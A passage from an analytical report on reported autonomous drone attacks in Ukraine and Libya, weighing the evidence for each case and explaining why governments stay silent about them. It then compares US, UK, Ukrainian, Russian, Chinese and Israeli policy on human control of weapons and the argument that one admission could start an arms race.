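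Kokhanovskyy also has something to gain from the story. Aero Center is developing an air-defence battery called ALITA, which has 64 interceptor drones on 16 launch platforms and a crew of two. RBC-Ukraine reports that an operator will give the final order in each interception, as Ukraine's rules require. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that Kokhanovskyy wants the government to relax those rules, and a story in which autonomous drones worked in combat helps his case. The story could still be true, since someone inventing a success to promote a product might have claimed more than a couple of soldiers and a truck.

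Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably won't, according to Cambridge researcher Gerald Mako in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Confirmation would be awkward because the defence ministry prohibits full autonomy in the last stage of an attack. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, a serving officer who had no part in the test, told *New Scientist* that his own unit always keeps an operator in control, which does not rule out full autonomy in other units. The Ukrainian embassy hosted the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke, but the state did not endorse what he said.

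Russia does not seem to have replied officially either. In *«Режим Терминатора»*, the pro-military Russian site Topwar repeated the claim and asked why nobody had yet eliminated the Ukrainian developers who boast of such things.

Retellings made the story sound more certain. Two days after the *New Scientist* article, *Line Crossed?* described the manufacturer as "confirming" the killings and changed "a couple of soldiers" to two. But Kokhanovskyy's word was the only evidence in June and still was in August, as UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* acknowledged. That article neither confirmed nor denied the story, and it was the closest the Ukrainian state came to commenting, since UNITED24 Media is a state-backed Ukrainian outlet.

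### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

The third case occurred on 6 July 2026, when a small Russian Molniya drone, which looks like a model aeroplane, came down towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. It failed to get round a building and exploded against the wall. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Ukraine's state news agency initially reported two dead and nine injured.

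Seven weeks later, on 24 August, the New York Times published the claim that the drone had selected its own target. Its findings rely on the Ukrainians who examined the wreckage, so they come from one side in the war. Officials did show reporters the wreckage of two drones, and Nvidia confirmed from the reporters' photographs that the computer in each was its Jetson Orin, a module for robots and computer vision that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia denied selling the modules in Russia but said it can't track what resellers do.

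Meduza's *NYT* (2026) goes through the investigators' reasons for thinking that the drones were fully autonomous. They are not equally strong.

| What investigators found | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna, and no radio signals from a group of about six drones | Nobody was steering them by radio | They could have been flying to a fixed point |
| A Jetson Orin computer and a camera | The drone could analyse images on board | The same module can be used for navigation or terminal guidance |
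| Stored pictures of the terrain | It could find its way without satellite navigation | Pictures for navigation don't select targets |
| Code for recognising kinds of object to attack | The software could pick out an object by itself | Whether it did so on this flight |

The onboard computer is the weakest evidence that a drone chose its own target. An older Russian drone, the V2U, carries the same Jetson module and uses it to compare what its camera sees with stored photographs of the ground, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Spider's Web's *Maszyna sama wybrała cel i zabiła. Ten dzień zapisze się w historii* (2026) notes that the V2U at first used AI only on the final approach. An investigator who finds a Jetson in a wreck therefore can't tell from the module alone whether the drone could select targets or only navigate.

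The missing antenna is better evidence, but it rules out an operator without showing what guided the drone instead. A drone can follow a list of waypoints and crash into the last one without recognising anything. Both armies also fly drones that are controlled through a fibre-optic cable and need no radio. A cable would normally leave a spool in the wreckage, and none of the reports mentions one.

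Spider's Web reports that the software, whose code was unencrypted, had been trained to recognise objects including petrol stations and propane tanks. A drone that only had to reach a set of coordinates would not need to recognise them.

Nobody has publicly shown the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, which is the main gap in the evidence. Meduza notes that it doesn't appear in the New York Times article. Reporters saw two other drones, which had failed to explode. The investigators seem to have reasoned that drones of the same type, with the same hardware and used in the same series of attacks, carried the same software. This is probably right, but Molniyas vary. One that Ukrainians recovered before the strike also had a camera and no antenna, but its computer was a FlyCore FC-202 board, according to Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile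 pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice*.

The reports mostly agree that operators chose the petrol station and the software then selected a target there, "most likely propane tanks" according to the International Business Times. The target is uncertain because investigators seem to have inferred it from what the software was trained to recognise. No log of the software's selection has become public.

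The drone never reached the tanks. If they were its target, the software had selected an object, and the three people died because the drone hit a wall on the way. The strike would then be an autonomous attack on an object that killed people, not an autonomous attack on people. On the ladder of admissions, even a full Russian confession would count only as autonomous use against objects. The operators would be no less responsible, because they sent a drone trained to find propane tanks to a place where civilians buy petrol.

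Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone selected its own target, and does not seem to have specifically denied it. It remains unproven whether this drone carried the same software as the other drones, and whether that software, rather than a preset point, determined where it dived. These gaps are fairly narrow compared with those in the other two cases.

### Has any government confirmed one?

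As of the start of December 2026, no government appears to have officially confirmed an autonomous attack on people. The day after the New York Times published its investigation, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close" to machines targeting humans autonomously, but they were evidently not ready to say that it had happened. Ryan Jenkins, a philosopher at Cal Poly who studies automated war, told the Los Angeles Times that it already had, and he would date it to the 2024 test.

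Ukraine has come closest to an admission, though about objects. The sequence of statements by Mykhailo Fedorov, its defence minister until July 2026, is instructive:

1. In June he told a Ukrainian broadcaster that drone autonomy was the next step, "when cheap drones will search for targets and destroy them", according to dev.ua's *Fedorov*. He was talking about the future.
2. On 1 July he credited the growing number of strikes on occupied Crimea to a "new technological stage of the war". He didn't say what the technologies were, as The Kyiv Independent's *Russia suffering 'one crisis after another' as Ukraine's drones hammer Crimea* (2026) reports.
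3. On 31 July, in an interview with the New York Times, he said that Ukraine's forces were testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently. They were meant to attack fuel depots and military equipment, and he said that no civilians had died.

NV's *БПЛА наносят оккупантам 95% потерь на фронте* shows that he was a former minister by the time the interview appeared. Had it appeared a week or two earlier, it would have been a ministerial acknowledgement of autonomous attacks rather than the recollections of an informed private citizen. His remark about civilians also doesn't cover soldiers. Meduza reports more broadly that there have been no reports of deaths from these attacks, but fuel depots have guards, and the absence of reports about a secret test in occupied territory is weak evidence that no one died.

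Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist, was still advising the defence minister when he wrote on Telegram about the recovered Molniya drone. He said that both Ukraine and Russia were in the first stages of testing autonomous target selection in combat, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. An adviser's social media post carries more official weight than a leak but less than a government statement. Like the other accounts, his leaves out what Ukraine's tests had hit.

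### Reasons to reveal and reasons to conceal

The best reason to announce a weapon is deterrence, because a weapon can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about it. razomua.media's *Defense Minister Unveiled "Air, Land, Economy" Strategy in NYT* reports that Fedorov compared autonomous weapons to nuclear ones in a New York Times interview. The comparison makes sense only if the other side knows the weapons exist. But a few drones that kill two soldiers don't frighten a state the way a nuclear test does. A country would have to show that it had thousands of working drones.

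Prestige and sales both give governments a reason to disclose autonomous attacks, especially in a country that hopes to live partly from its arms industry. NV reports that the Ukrainian government announced a mechanism for controlled arms exports on 1 July 2026, and that by the next day it had signed six agreements, with more than 20 other countries working to join. Combat use helps sell weapons, and companies have a stronger incentive to publicise it than ministries do. That may be why a company head described the 2024 test and the government didn't. But sales can also be a reason to play autonomy down. When STM's product was getting worldwide attention, the company's chief executive insisted that an operator had to press a button before it could attack.

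On the other hand, disclosure can help the enemy adapt. Spider's Web reports that residents of Zaporizhzhia have put plastic covers around propane tanks to confuse the recognition software, which presumably works better when people know what the software looks for. The Ukrainian army planned to look for its own countermeasures quietly, according to Beskrestnov. But when Ukraine publicised its evidence, it revealed that its specialists had read the code, which gave Russia a strong reason to encrypt the next batch.

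Governments also stay silent to avoid legal liability. If a government admits that software chose the target, it must explain how the commander could know that the attack would be lawful, and prosecutors will ask who wrote the target list. Without an admission, prosecutors may struggle to build a case. Mako points out that a weapon with no data link may leave no operator logs or video, so its owner can easily deny a violation. The lack of video would also make it hard for an honest government to prove that its drone's attack was lawful. In the 2024 test, the worst evidence against Ukraine would be Kokhanovskyy's own description, because "everything it sees will be killed" is close to an admission that the attack was indiscriminate.

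Stigma is harder to measure than legal risk, and the two overlap. One academic who spoke to *New Scientist* about the 2024 test called it horrendous and an offence against human dignity, although the dead were soldiers in an invading army and a pilot could legally have killed them. Ukraine depends on weapons and money from other countries, whose voters may well share that view. An ally that admitted to such attacks would cause trouble for the governments supporting it, even if nobody took it to court.

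The silence may also mean that the test went poorly. Ten drones hit a couple of soldiers and a truck, and Kokhanovskyy said that nobody took the method further. Another academic concluded from this that keeping people in the loop must work better, according to Tom's Hardware. The ministry's ban would explain the lack of a follow-up just as well, so we can't tell which it was, but governments seldom publicize experiments they dropped.

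### Does secrecy protect the weapon?

*Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), by Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, examines how states handled secret military capabilities in the Cold War. Revealing a capability can change how a rival judges the balance of power, but the rival may then find a way to counter it. In their account, the choice depends mostly on how well the rival could respond if it knew and on how unique the capability is, because a state with several ways of doing the same job can more easily do without one. A state should therefore keep a capability secret if it is unique and easy to counter, and consider revealing it if it is neither.

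Whether disclosure makes autonomous drones less effective depends on what the owner reveals. Drones without a radio link appeal to armed forces mainly because the enemy has no link to jam, and an announcement doesn't change that. Beskrestnov warned Ukrainians that a drone detector would no longer save them, and they can't solve that problem just by knowing its cause. But an enemy could exploit the list of targets, as the plastic covers show, and also the software's weaknesses or the angle from which it recognises a tank. Green and Long's reasoning would therefore lead a government to admit that it has such drones but hide how they recognise targets. Armed forces do roughly this with ship defences, which they advertise without revealing the settings.

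The argument about uniqueness also suggests that governments will become more open over time. In 2024 a drone that hunted by itself would have been new. By the summer of 2026, according to Beskrestnov, both sides were testing the idea, so neither would have revealed much by saying so. The story of the 2024 test did come out in 2026, which fits the argument, but it came from a businessman, and Kyiv stayed silent. Concern about countermeasures can explain why the technical details are secret, but it doesn't explain well why a government still won't confirm, two years later, that the test happened.

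The need to protect technical secrets explains even less about Russia's silence over Zaporizhzhia, since that silence protected nothing technical once Ukraine had the computers and the code. Russian specialists likewise wrote a technical report on the Bumblebee, a Ukrainian drone that finishes an attack on a target chosen by its pilot, and remarked on the quality of its chips, according to Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul*. Because drones fall on enemy territory every day in this war, their owners can delay the enemy's engineers only briefly.

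The Libyan case barely tests the theory. STM was openly selling the Kargu-2, so its capabilities were no secret and only its use was worth hiding. The arms embargo on Libya gave Türkiye a reason unrelated to autonomy to stay quiet about that use.

### Do rivals help to keep the secret?

Austin Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018) describes cases in which a rival knows a government's secret and helps to keep it. In his best-known example, the Korean War, Soviet pilots flew combat missions against the Americans, who found out and said nothing. Both sides wanted to keep the war limited, and if the public had learned that Soviets were killing Americans, the US government would have come under pressure to widen it.

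Carson's argument can explain the silence about autonomous attacks only if the rival knows about the attack and fears what would follow from saying so. Ukraine knew about the attack in Zaporizhzhia but plainly didn't fear disclosing it, since it invited reporters to photograph the wreckage. It had no reason to protect Russia from embarrassment, and it is hard to think of anything Russia would have done in response that it wasn't already doing. Carson's argument is about wars that both sides want to keep limited, and few limits remained in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

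It isn't clear that the 2024 test meets the first condition. Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar would have seen quadcopters attacking them, which was routine there. A jamming crew might have noticed that the drones weren't transmitting, but there is no sign that before June 2026 anybody in Moscow concluded that they were autonomous. After that, Russia had grounds for an accusation but seems to have made little official use of them. Moscow may have tolerated the test because Russia was testing the same thing. Or it may have reasonably doubted the story, or preferred not to raise the subject of killer drones.

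Libya is the best fit of the three. Haftar also had foreign backers, including the United Arab Emirates and Russia, and the UN Panel accused them, like Türkiye, of breaking the arms embargo. A government facing that accusation has good reason to avoid discussing who sent which drone. However, these governments would have been tolerating each other's arms deliveries, and the weapons' autonomy would have been only a detail. In any case, the Panel published its findings.

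So Carson's theory mostly fails here, and Green and Long's explains only why governments withhold technical details. Legal liability and stigma are more likely explanations for their refusal to admit that an attack was autonomous. Some of the silence isn't specific to autonomy, though. Armies seldom volunteer that they have killed civilians, whatever the weapon, so we can infer little about Russia's view of autonomous drones from its silence about the petrol station attack in Zaporizhzhia.

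Fedorov's Crimea interview is more informative about why governments stay silent. If they were hiding autonomy mainly to protect the technology, they would be about as reluctant to discuss attacks on depots as attacks on soldiers, since the software is much the same. If they mainly fear blame, they should disclose attacks on depots first. Fedorov disclosed that the drones choose their own targets, said that these were fuel and equipment, and added that no civilians had died. This suggests that he worried more about blame than about countermeasures, though he is only one man and had left office.

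## What governments say about human control, and how it has changed

Governments that refuse to discuss particular attacks are usually willing to discuss how much control people will keep over weapons. Their statements fall into four kinds:

- A ban on oneself: our forces will not use weapons that select their own targets.
- A promise of human judgment: people will exercise judgment over the use of force.
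- A reservation of freedom to act: we may use such weapons, within the law.
- A conditional statement: we may have to use them if our rivals do.

Only a ban rules out autonomous weapons. A promise of human judgment still permits them, although it sounds almost as strict. A commander can exercise judgment when he activates a weapon and sets its limits, then leave the choice of target to the software. Conditional statements matter most for arms races, because they tie a government's policy to what other states do.

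### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued on 21 November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive aimed to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on things nobody meant to attack.

Under the directive, designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must also pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. In a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) listed the main safeguards: a weapon must work as intended, stay within a limited area, let people stop it and resist enemy manipulation.

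Most autonomous weapons need extra approval. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review a proposed weapon before formal development begins, and a similar panel reviews it again before units receive it. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

Several kinds of system are exempt from this review. The most important are defences like Phalanx, which protect bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. A person must supervise them, and they may target objects but not people. Cyber weapons are also exempt, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The directive doesn't cover early laboratory research at all.

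The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Even so, Lawfare describes a widespread belief, including inside the Pentagon, that it bans some. The senior review may have encouraged this belief, because as of 2019 no weapon was known to have gone through it. The armed services may have had nothing to submit, or they may have avoided proposing weapons that would need the review.

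The word "appropriate" gives the Pentagon a lot of discretion. Human Rights Watch objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level of judgment is or who decides. In a 2018 paper for the CCW experts, the United States defended the word as a flexible term because no single level suits every weapon and situation. This is reasonable, since a gun that shoots down missiles needs less supervision than a drone over a town. But it also means that an outsider can hardly ever show that the Pentagon has broken its promise.

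The 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons systems changed little. According to the Pentagon's own account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the core stayed the same, but new technology, a reorganised department and a different security environment had called for an update. Horowitz said that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. The revision created a working group to help with senior reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). It also replaced "shall" with "will" throughout. Human Rights Watch read this as weakening the obligation, but a Pentagon official attributed it to the department's style guide.

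### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

A larger change came in joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to fire at. The Pentagon approved a new edition in April 2026 without announcing it. The document isn't classified, but the Pentagon doesn't release it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. The public knows about the new one from a June 2026 Bloomberg report, which NDTV republished.

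A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. It then envisions putting the human on the loop, with AI initiating actions and people monitoring them. It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI together "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

This statement is in an official document, but "may require" makes it conditional. It doesn't order or commit anyone to do anything, and a weapon would still have to satisfy Directive 3000.09. "Completely autonomous systems" is also vague, because the manual covers the whole targeting process and the phrase could include software that ranks targets as well as weapons that attack them.

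The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. It cautions against over-reliance on AI without human oversight. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war, whatever tools they use. A spokesperson for the Joint Staff called the revisions "significant" and said they came out of several years of work, including exercises and wargames. The previous update was in September 2024, under a different president, so at least some of that work may have begun before the current administration.

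### The update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on AI in national security. He ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year.

As of 2 December, no updated directive seems to have appeared, and there are no public reports of what it would contain. The Pentagon may be late, as it has been busy with other deadlines. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November with a timetable for that planned command. Part of the new policy might also be secret, since the president ordered a classified annex to his memorandum with the same 90-day deadline.

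Under the president's memorandum, agencies are to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adopt AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllable means that people can monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A weapon with a human on the loop could meet that standard. The directive's phrase about human judgment over the use of force doesn't appear in the memorandum, though this doesn't prove that the Pentagon will drop it. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them.

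Gallego's letter to Hegseth, sent a week after the memorandum, shows what critics fear from a quick rewrite. He worried about accidental attacks on American troops and on civilians in the countries that host them. An enemy might even provoke such an accident by deceiving a weapon the Pentagon had fielded too soon, in the hope that an angry host government would close its bases or airspace to American forces. He also asked whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons on their territory.

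Congress may set firmer rules itself. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would put both the review process and the requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, and that records be kept of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Read strictly, this would exclude a weapon like the original Harpy, which nobody can supervise after launch, and would make the draft much closer to a partial ban than the directive is. However, the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and its only categorical prohibition concerns decisions to launch or detonate nuclear weapons.

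### Is the Pentagon's June statement true?

When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine in June, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that "Department AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". The second claim is false if it covers all American weapons, because the United States has listed Phalanx and other missile defences as autonomous weapon systems.

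There are two ways to reconcile the statement with those weapons. One depends on what "critical operational decisions" means. The Pentagon could say that the critical decision is switching a gun to automatic mode, which a person does. But then almost any weapon would have a human in the loop, including the Harpy, because someone has to launch it.

The other relies on the term "AI technologies". Phalanx dates from the 1970s and follows fixed rules about an object's speed and path, which most people wouldn't call AI. But the president's memorandum uses the definition of AI in federal law, which covers machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people. Phalanx predicts whether a missile will hit the ship and then fires or holds its fire. However, the same law also describes AI as building models and drawing inferences from them, which a simple set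 of rules arguably doesn't do. So the official may have been right about AI while giving readers a mistaken idea about American weapons.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes an earlier statement in which the department maintained that, under Directive 3000.09, "a human operator has always been in the loop" when it uses autonomous capabilities. That is hard to reconcile with the directive, which has a separate category for autonomous weapons that a person only supervises. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS had pointed out that the directive did not require a human in the loop and that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy.

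The June statement also covers only what the department's AI does now. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, an AI company whose models it uses on classified networks, suggests that it wants to keep open the option of fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models in such weapons, saying that the models weren't reliable enough yet. Transformer reports that Hegseth responded by ordering his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. If the Pentagon's AI doesn't select targets and never will, Anthropic's condition would not have restricted the Pentagon. But the Pentagon may have objected to any supplier having a veto over its operations. The president's memorandum supports this explanation, because it forbids arrangements that would let a company prevent the use of an AI system that the forces depend on.

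Hours after Hegseth's order, the Pentagon reached a deal with a rival company, OpenAI. OpenAI says a human will stay in the loop for weapons that its models assist "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment but not a human in the loop. It could weaken further if the updated directive requires less.

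The Pentagon doesn't always follow its own softer guidelines either. On 14 October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's six principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the principles come from a 2021 memo that isn't binding in the way the directive is. Still, it is hard to be confident that a human will always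 be in the loop if an official doesn't know whether anyone will monitor the system.

### The British debate

In its 2017 doctrine, Britain promised that its weapons would always remain under human control. By mid-2026, defence officials were considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. One official told the newspaper that "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop". Semafor adds that other NATO countries were debating similar changes.

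The evidence for the British debate is thin. The official was anonymous, and people inside a ministry sometimes leak an internal dispute to help their side win. Britain does not seem to have announced a decision to lift the requirement.

The best official guide to the British position is Luke Pollard's statement to parliament in late 2026 that Britain would seek to use autonomous weapons responsibly, which leaves it free to use them. It's unclear whether the old requirement still applied by then, or how strictly it ever did. Britain already had the Brimstone missile, which has an area-search mode, so it had either made an exception or counted the choice of area as the choice of target.

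### Ukraine's bar on full autonomy

Of the six governments in this section, Ukraine comes closest to banning its own use of fully autonomous weapons. UNITED24 Media reported in August 2026 that the defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception. But it also reported that Ukraine has no official policy or framework on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. Both could be true if the prohibition is an internal rule rather than published policy. A minister could then relax it without a vote in parliament, and outsiders might not notice.

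Jamming makes the rule hardest to keep. A person can verify a target in the last seconds only if the drone can still send back a picture, and the Russians try to cut that link. When they succeed, the drone has to break off, attack a target that the operator chose earlier, or choose one itself. Semafor reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming cuts off the operator. A strict ban therefore hampers the army most where jamming is worst. Drones controlled through fibre-optic cables avoid this problem, since nobody can jam the cables.

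Manufacturers such as Kokhanovskyy want the rule relaxed too. The Crimea tests that Fedorov described in July broke the rule unless it allows experiments or applies only to some kinds of attack, so the ministry may have approved exceptions. In September the ministry said that a human decides to use the technology, which is weaker than the ban because it doesn't mention verifying the target.

Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, doubts that the rule achieves much even when soldiers obey it. He told UNITED24 Media that having a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to a fast and apparently authoritative machine. He is probably right about an operator with two seconds to decide and no other information. With more time, even a deferential operator could notice that the target is an ambulance. Hoskins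 also expects a country whose existence is at stake to use whatever means it can. If so, Ukraine's ban may last only as long as the army can defend the country without breaking it.

### Russia, China and Israel

In autumn 2025, Russia's delegation told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that autonomous weapons can show "far more effectiveness" than a human operator and make miscalculation and error less likely. *Russia’s faith in ‘error-free’ killer robots* (2026), which quotes the statement, objects that it is wrong to let a machine choose to kill a person, however rarely the machine errs.

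The accuracy claim is plausible in some situations. Software doesn't get tired or frightened, and a ship's gun can react to a missile faster than a sailor can. To support the claim in general, Russia would need to compare human and machine errors against the same targets under the same conditions, but it doesn't seem to have published such a comparison. The crash in Zaporizhzhia doesn't refute the claim, because piloted drones also hit walls and a single accident can't show how often such drones fail.

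Russia's argument also works against promises of human control. If machines make fewer mistakes than people, requiring a person to approve each attack would cause more mistakes. Russia thus reserves the freedom to field such weapons regardless of what other countries do, so it wouldn't need to wait for another country's admission first.

China and Israel have disclosed much less about their own forces, and neither seems to have published a rule on when its troops may let a weapon select targets. China's 2018 paper described a weapon so extreme that refusing to use it would restrict the Chinese army very little. In 2025, China abstained on the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons, and Israel voted against it. These votes are the best available clues to their policies, but they are weak evidence of what either country tells its own commanders.

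### The six governments compared

The table shows each government's latest known statement. The United States and Ukraine each have a second row because each has made statements of different kinds.

| Country | Statement | Date and source | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Its AI does not select or strike targets by itself | June 2026, Pentagon official, in NDTV | Promise of human judgment |
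| United States | Fast warfare and rivals' AI may require completely autonomous systems | April 2026, targeting doctrine, in NDTV | Conditional statement |
| United Kingdom | Autonomous weapons can reduce risks to troops, and Britain will seek to use them responsibly | Late 2026, Luke Pollard in parliament, in UA.News | Reservation of freedom |
| Ukraine | A human decides to use the technology | September 2026, defence ministry, in the Hindustan Times | Promise of human judgment |
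| Ukraine | Full autonomy is forbidden, and a person must verify the target | August 2026, ministry rules, in UNITED24 Media | Ban on oneself, in an internal rule |
| Russia | Such weapons can be more effective than a human operator | Autumn 2025, UN delegation, in *Russia’s faith in ‘error-free’ killer robots* | Reservation of freedom, by implication |
| China | None found on its own forces; abstained on the UN resolution | 2025, UN vote, in *Russia’s faith in ‘error-free’ killer robots* | Unclear |
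| Israel | None found on its own forces; voted against the UN resolution | 2025, UN vote, in *Russia’s faith in ‘error-free’ killer robots* | Reservation of freedom, by implication |

### Why a conditional statement matters

A government that makes a conditional statement announces in advance what would change its policy. Suppose a Chinese minister declared that his country's drones were now selecting their own targets. American officials who wanted to do the same would already have a justification in the targeting doctrine, which they could quote to Congress and to the officials who review new weapons. Opponents would have to argue against approved doctrine as well as the fear of falling behind.

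The condition in the American doctrine is the speed of war together with rivals' advances in AI, and intelligence reports could persuade the Pentagon of both without an admission from another state. In his June memorandum, the president already accuses unnamed competitors of using AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". So the administration could argue that the condition is already met, although no rival has admitted to anything. An admission would mostly add publicity, because a president can quote a foreign minister in public more easily than a secret intelligence assessment.

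An admission would matter even less to the British official quoted in the Financial Times, because he already assumed that adversaries wouldn't care about human control.

Conditional statements could also be meant as deterrence. A government warns its rivals that they will gain no lasting advantage from going first, because it will match them. If they believe the warning, they have less reason to start. But a rival might instead conclude that the government will build the weapons anyway, and hurry to get ahead. Deterrence also requires rivals to hear the warning, and the Pentagon approved the doctrine quietly and didn't publish it, so deterrence is an unlikely explanation for the American sentence. It fits the British remark better, since the official made it to a newspaper, although his most obvious audience was in London.

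Others might see the statement as a negotiating position, because a state that has kept its freedom to build a weapon can trade that freedom for limits on others. A government with this aim would at some point promise to hold back if its rivals did. The American doctrine, as Bloomberg describes it, contains no such offer, and the United States voted against the UN resolution in 2025.

Another, more ordinary explanation for the doctrine is that military planners write chapters about the future to avoid being accused of overlooking something, and use "may require" to cover a possibility without recommending it. The updated Directive 3000.09 will be better evidence of the Pentagon's intentions. If the Pentagon removes the senior review for weapons that attack without supervision, it will have acted on the doctrine's forecast before any rival has admitted to fielding such a weapon.

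## The argument that one admission leads others to follow

AI researchers released the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* at a conference in July 2015. More than 34,000 people have signed it, including Stephen Hawking and many AI researchers. The signatories argued that if any major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, "a global arms race is virtually inevitable". They reasoned that these weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, need no costly or rare materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them, and terrorists and dictators would sooner or later buy them on the black market.

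Gerald Mako made a similar argument in Small Wars Journal in August 2026, after the reports of the Ukrainian test near Bakhmut. He expects that the first state to normalise fully autonomous lethal strikes "will reset expectations for everyone else". He thinks that once the weapons prove effective in combat, pressure to adopt them will build quickly, even on states that would rather keep people involved in the decision.

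Ryan Jenkins, the philosopher who would date the first autonomous killings to that test, told the Los Angeles Times in the same month that countries find it much harder to give up a weapon once they have used it in battle and seen an advantage. In his view, campaigners were racing to ban these weapons before anyone had shown they were useful, and they have basically lost.

None of these arguments is quite about an admission. The letter's trigger is a major power developing the weapons, Mako's is a state making their use normal, and Jenkins's is success in battle. A state could do all three and say nothing, or it could admit to a weapon that hardly works. To get from these arguments to the claim that one admission would lead others to follow, we need four premises:

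1. The admission tells rivals something they didn't know.
2. What they learn makes deploying such weapons look more useful, or less costly politically.
3. Rivals can follow quickly.
4. Nothing offsets the pressure to follow.

### Do rivals learn anything new?

A rival's intelligence service may already know what a government admits. Ukraine and Russia study each other's captured drones, so the enemy would learn little from a minister's statement about one. Mako doubts that states need solid confirmation before they start to adapt, noting that even disputed or misunderstood claims have shaped military doctrine and purchases. If he is right, the unconfirmed reports of 2026 have already had some of the effect people expect from an admission.

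Spies may know that a rival's drone can select its own targets but not whether commanders ever let it. An official statement that they do would then be new information. Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, modelled a country with two adversaries, one inclined to attack if the country is weak and the other inclined to attack first if it is building up its strength. Whether the country can sensibly stay ambiguous depends partly on how accurate its adversaries' intelligence is. By the same logic, an admission reveals the most to rivals with the least accurate intelligence.

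Rivals may doubt an admission they can't check, but even an exaggerated claim can set off a build-up. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager recount in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). The US Air Force also overestimated the Soviet programme, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

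So the first premise is weak for two armies that collect each other's wreckage every day, and stronger for countries that watch each other from a distance. Even when spies learn nothing from an admission, it is news to parliaments and voters, and ministers can then discuss openly what they previously knew only from secret reports.

### Is the news encouraging?

An admission doesn't show that the weapon worked. A sceptical general would hardly be impressed if Kyiv confirmed the 2024 test, or if Moscow confirmed that its drone had selected its own target in Zaporizhzhia. The test had modest results, and the Russian drone hit a wall. Evidence that the weapon confers an advantage, which is Jenkins's condition, seems more likely to persuade the general, and burning fuel depots can provide that evidence without an official statement.

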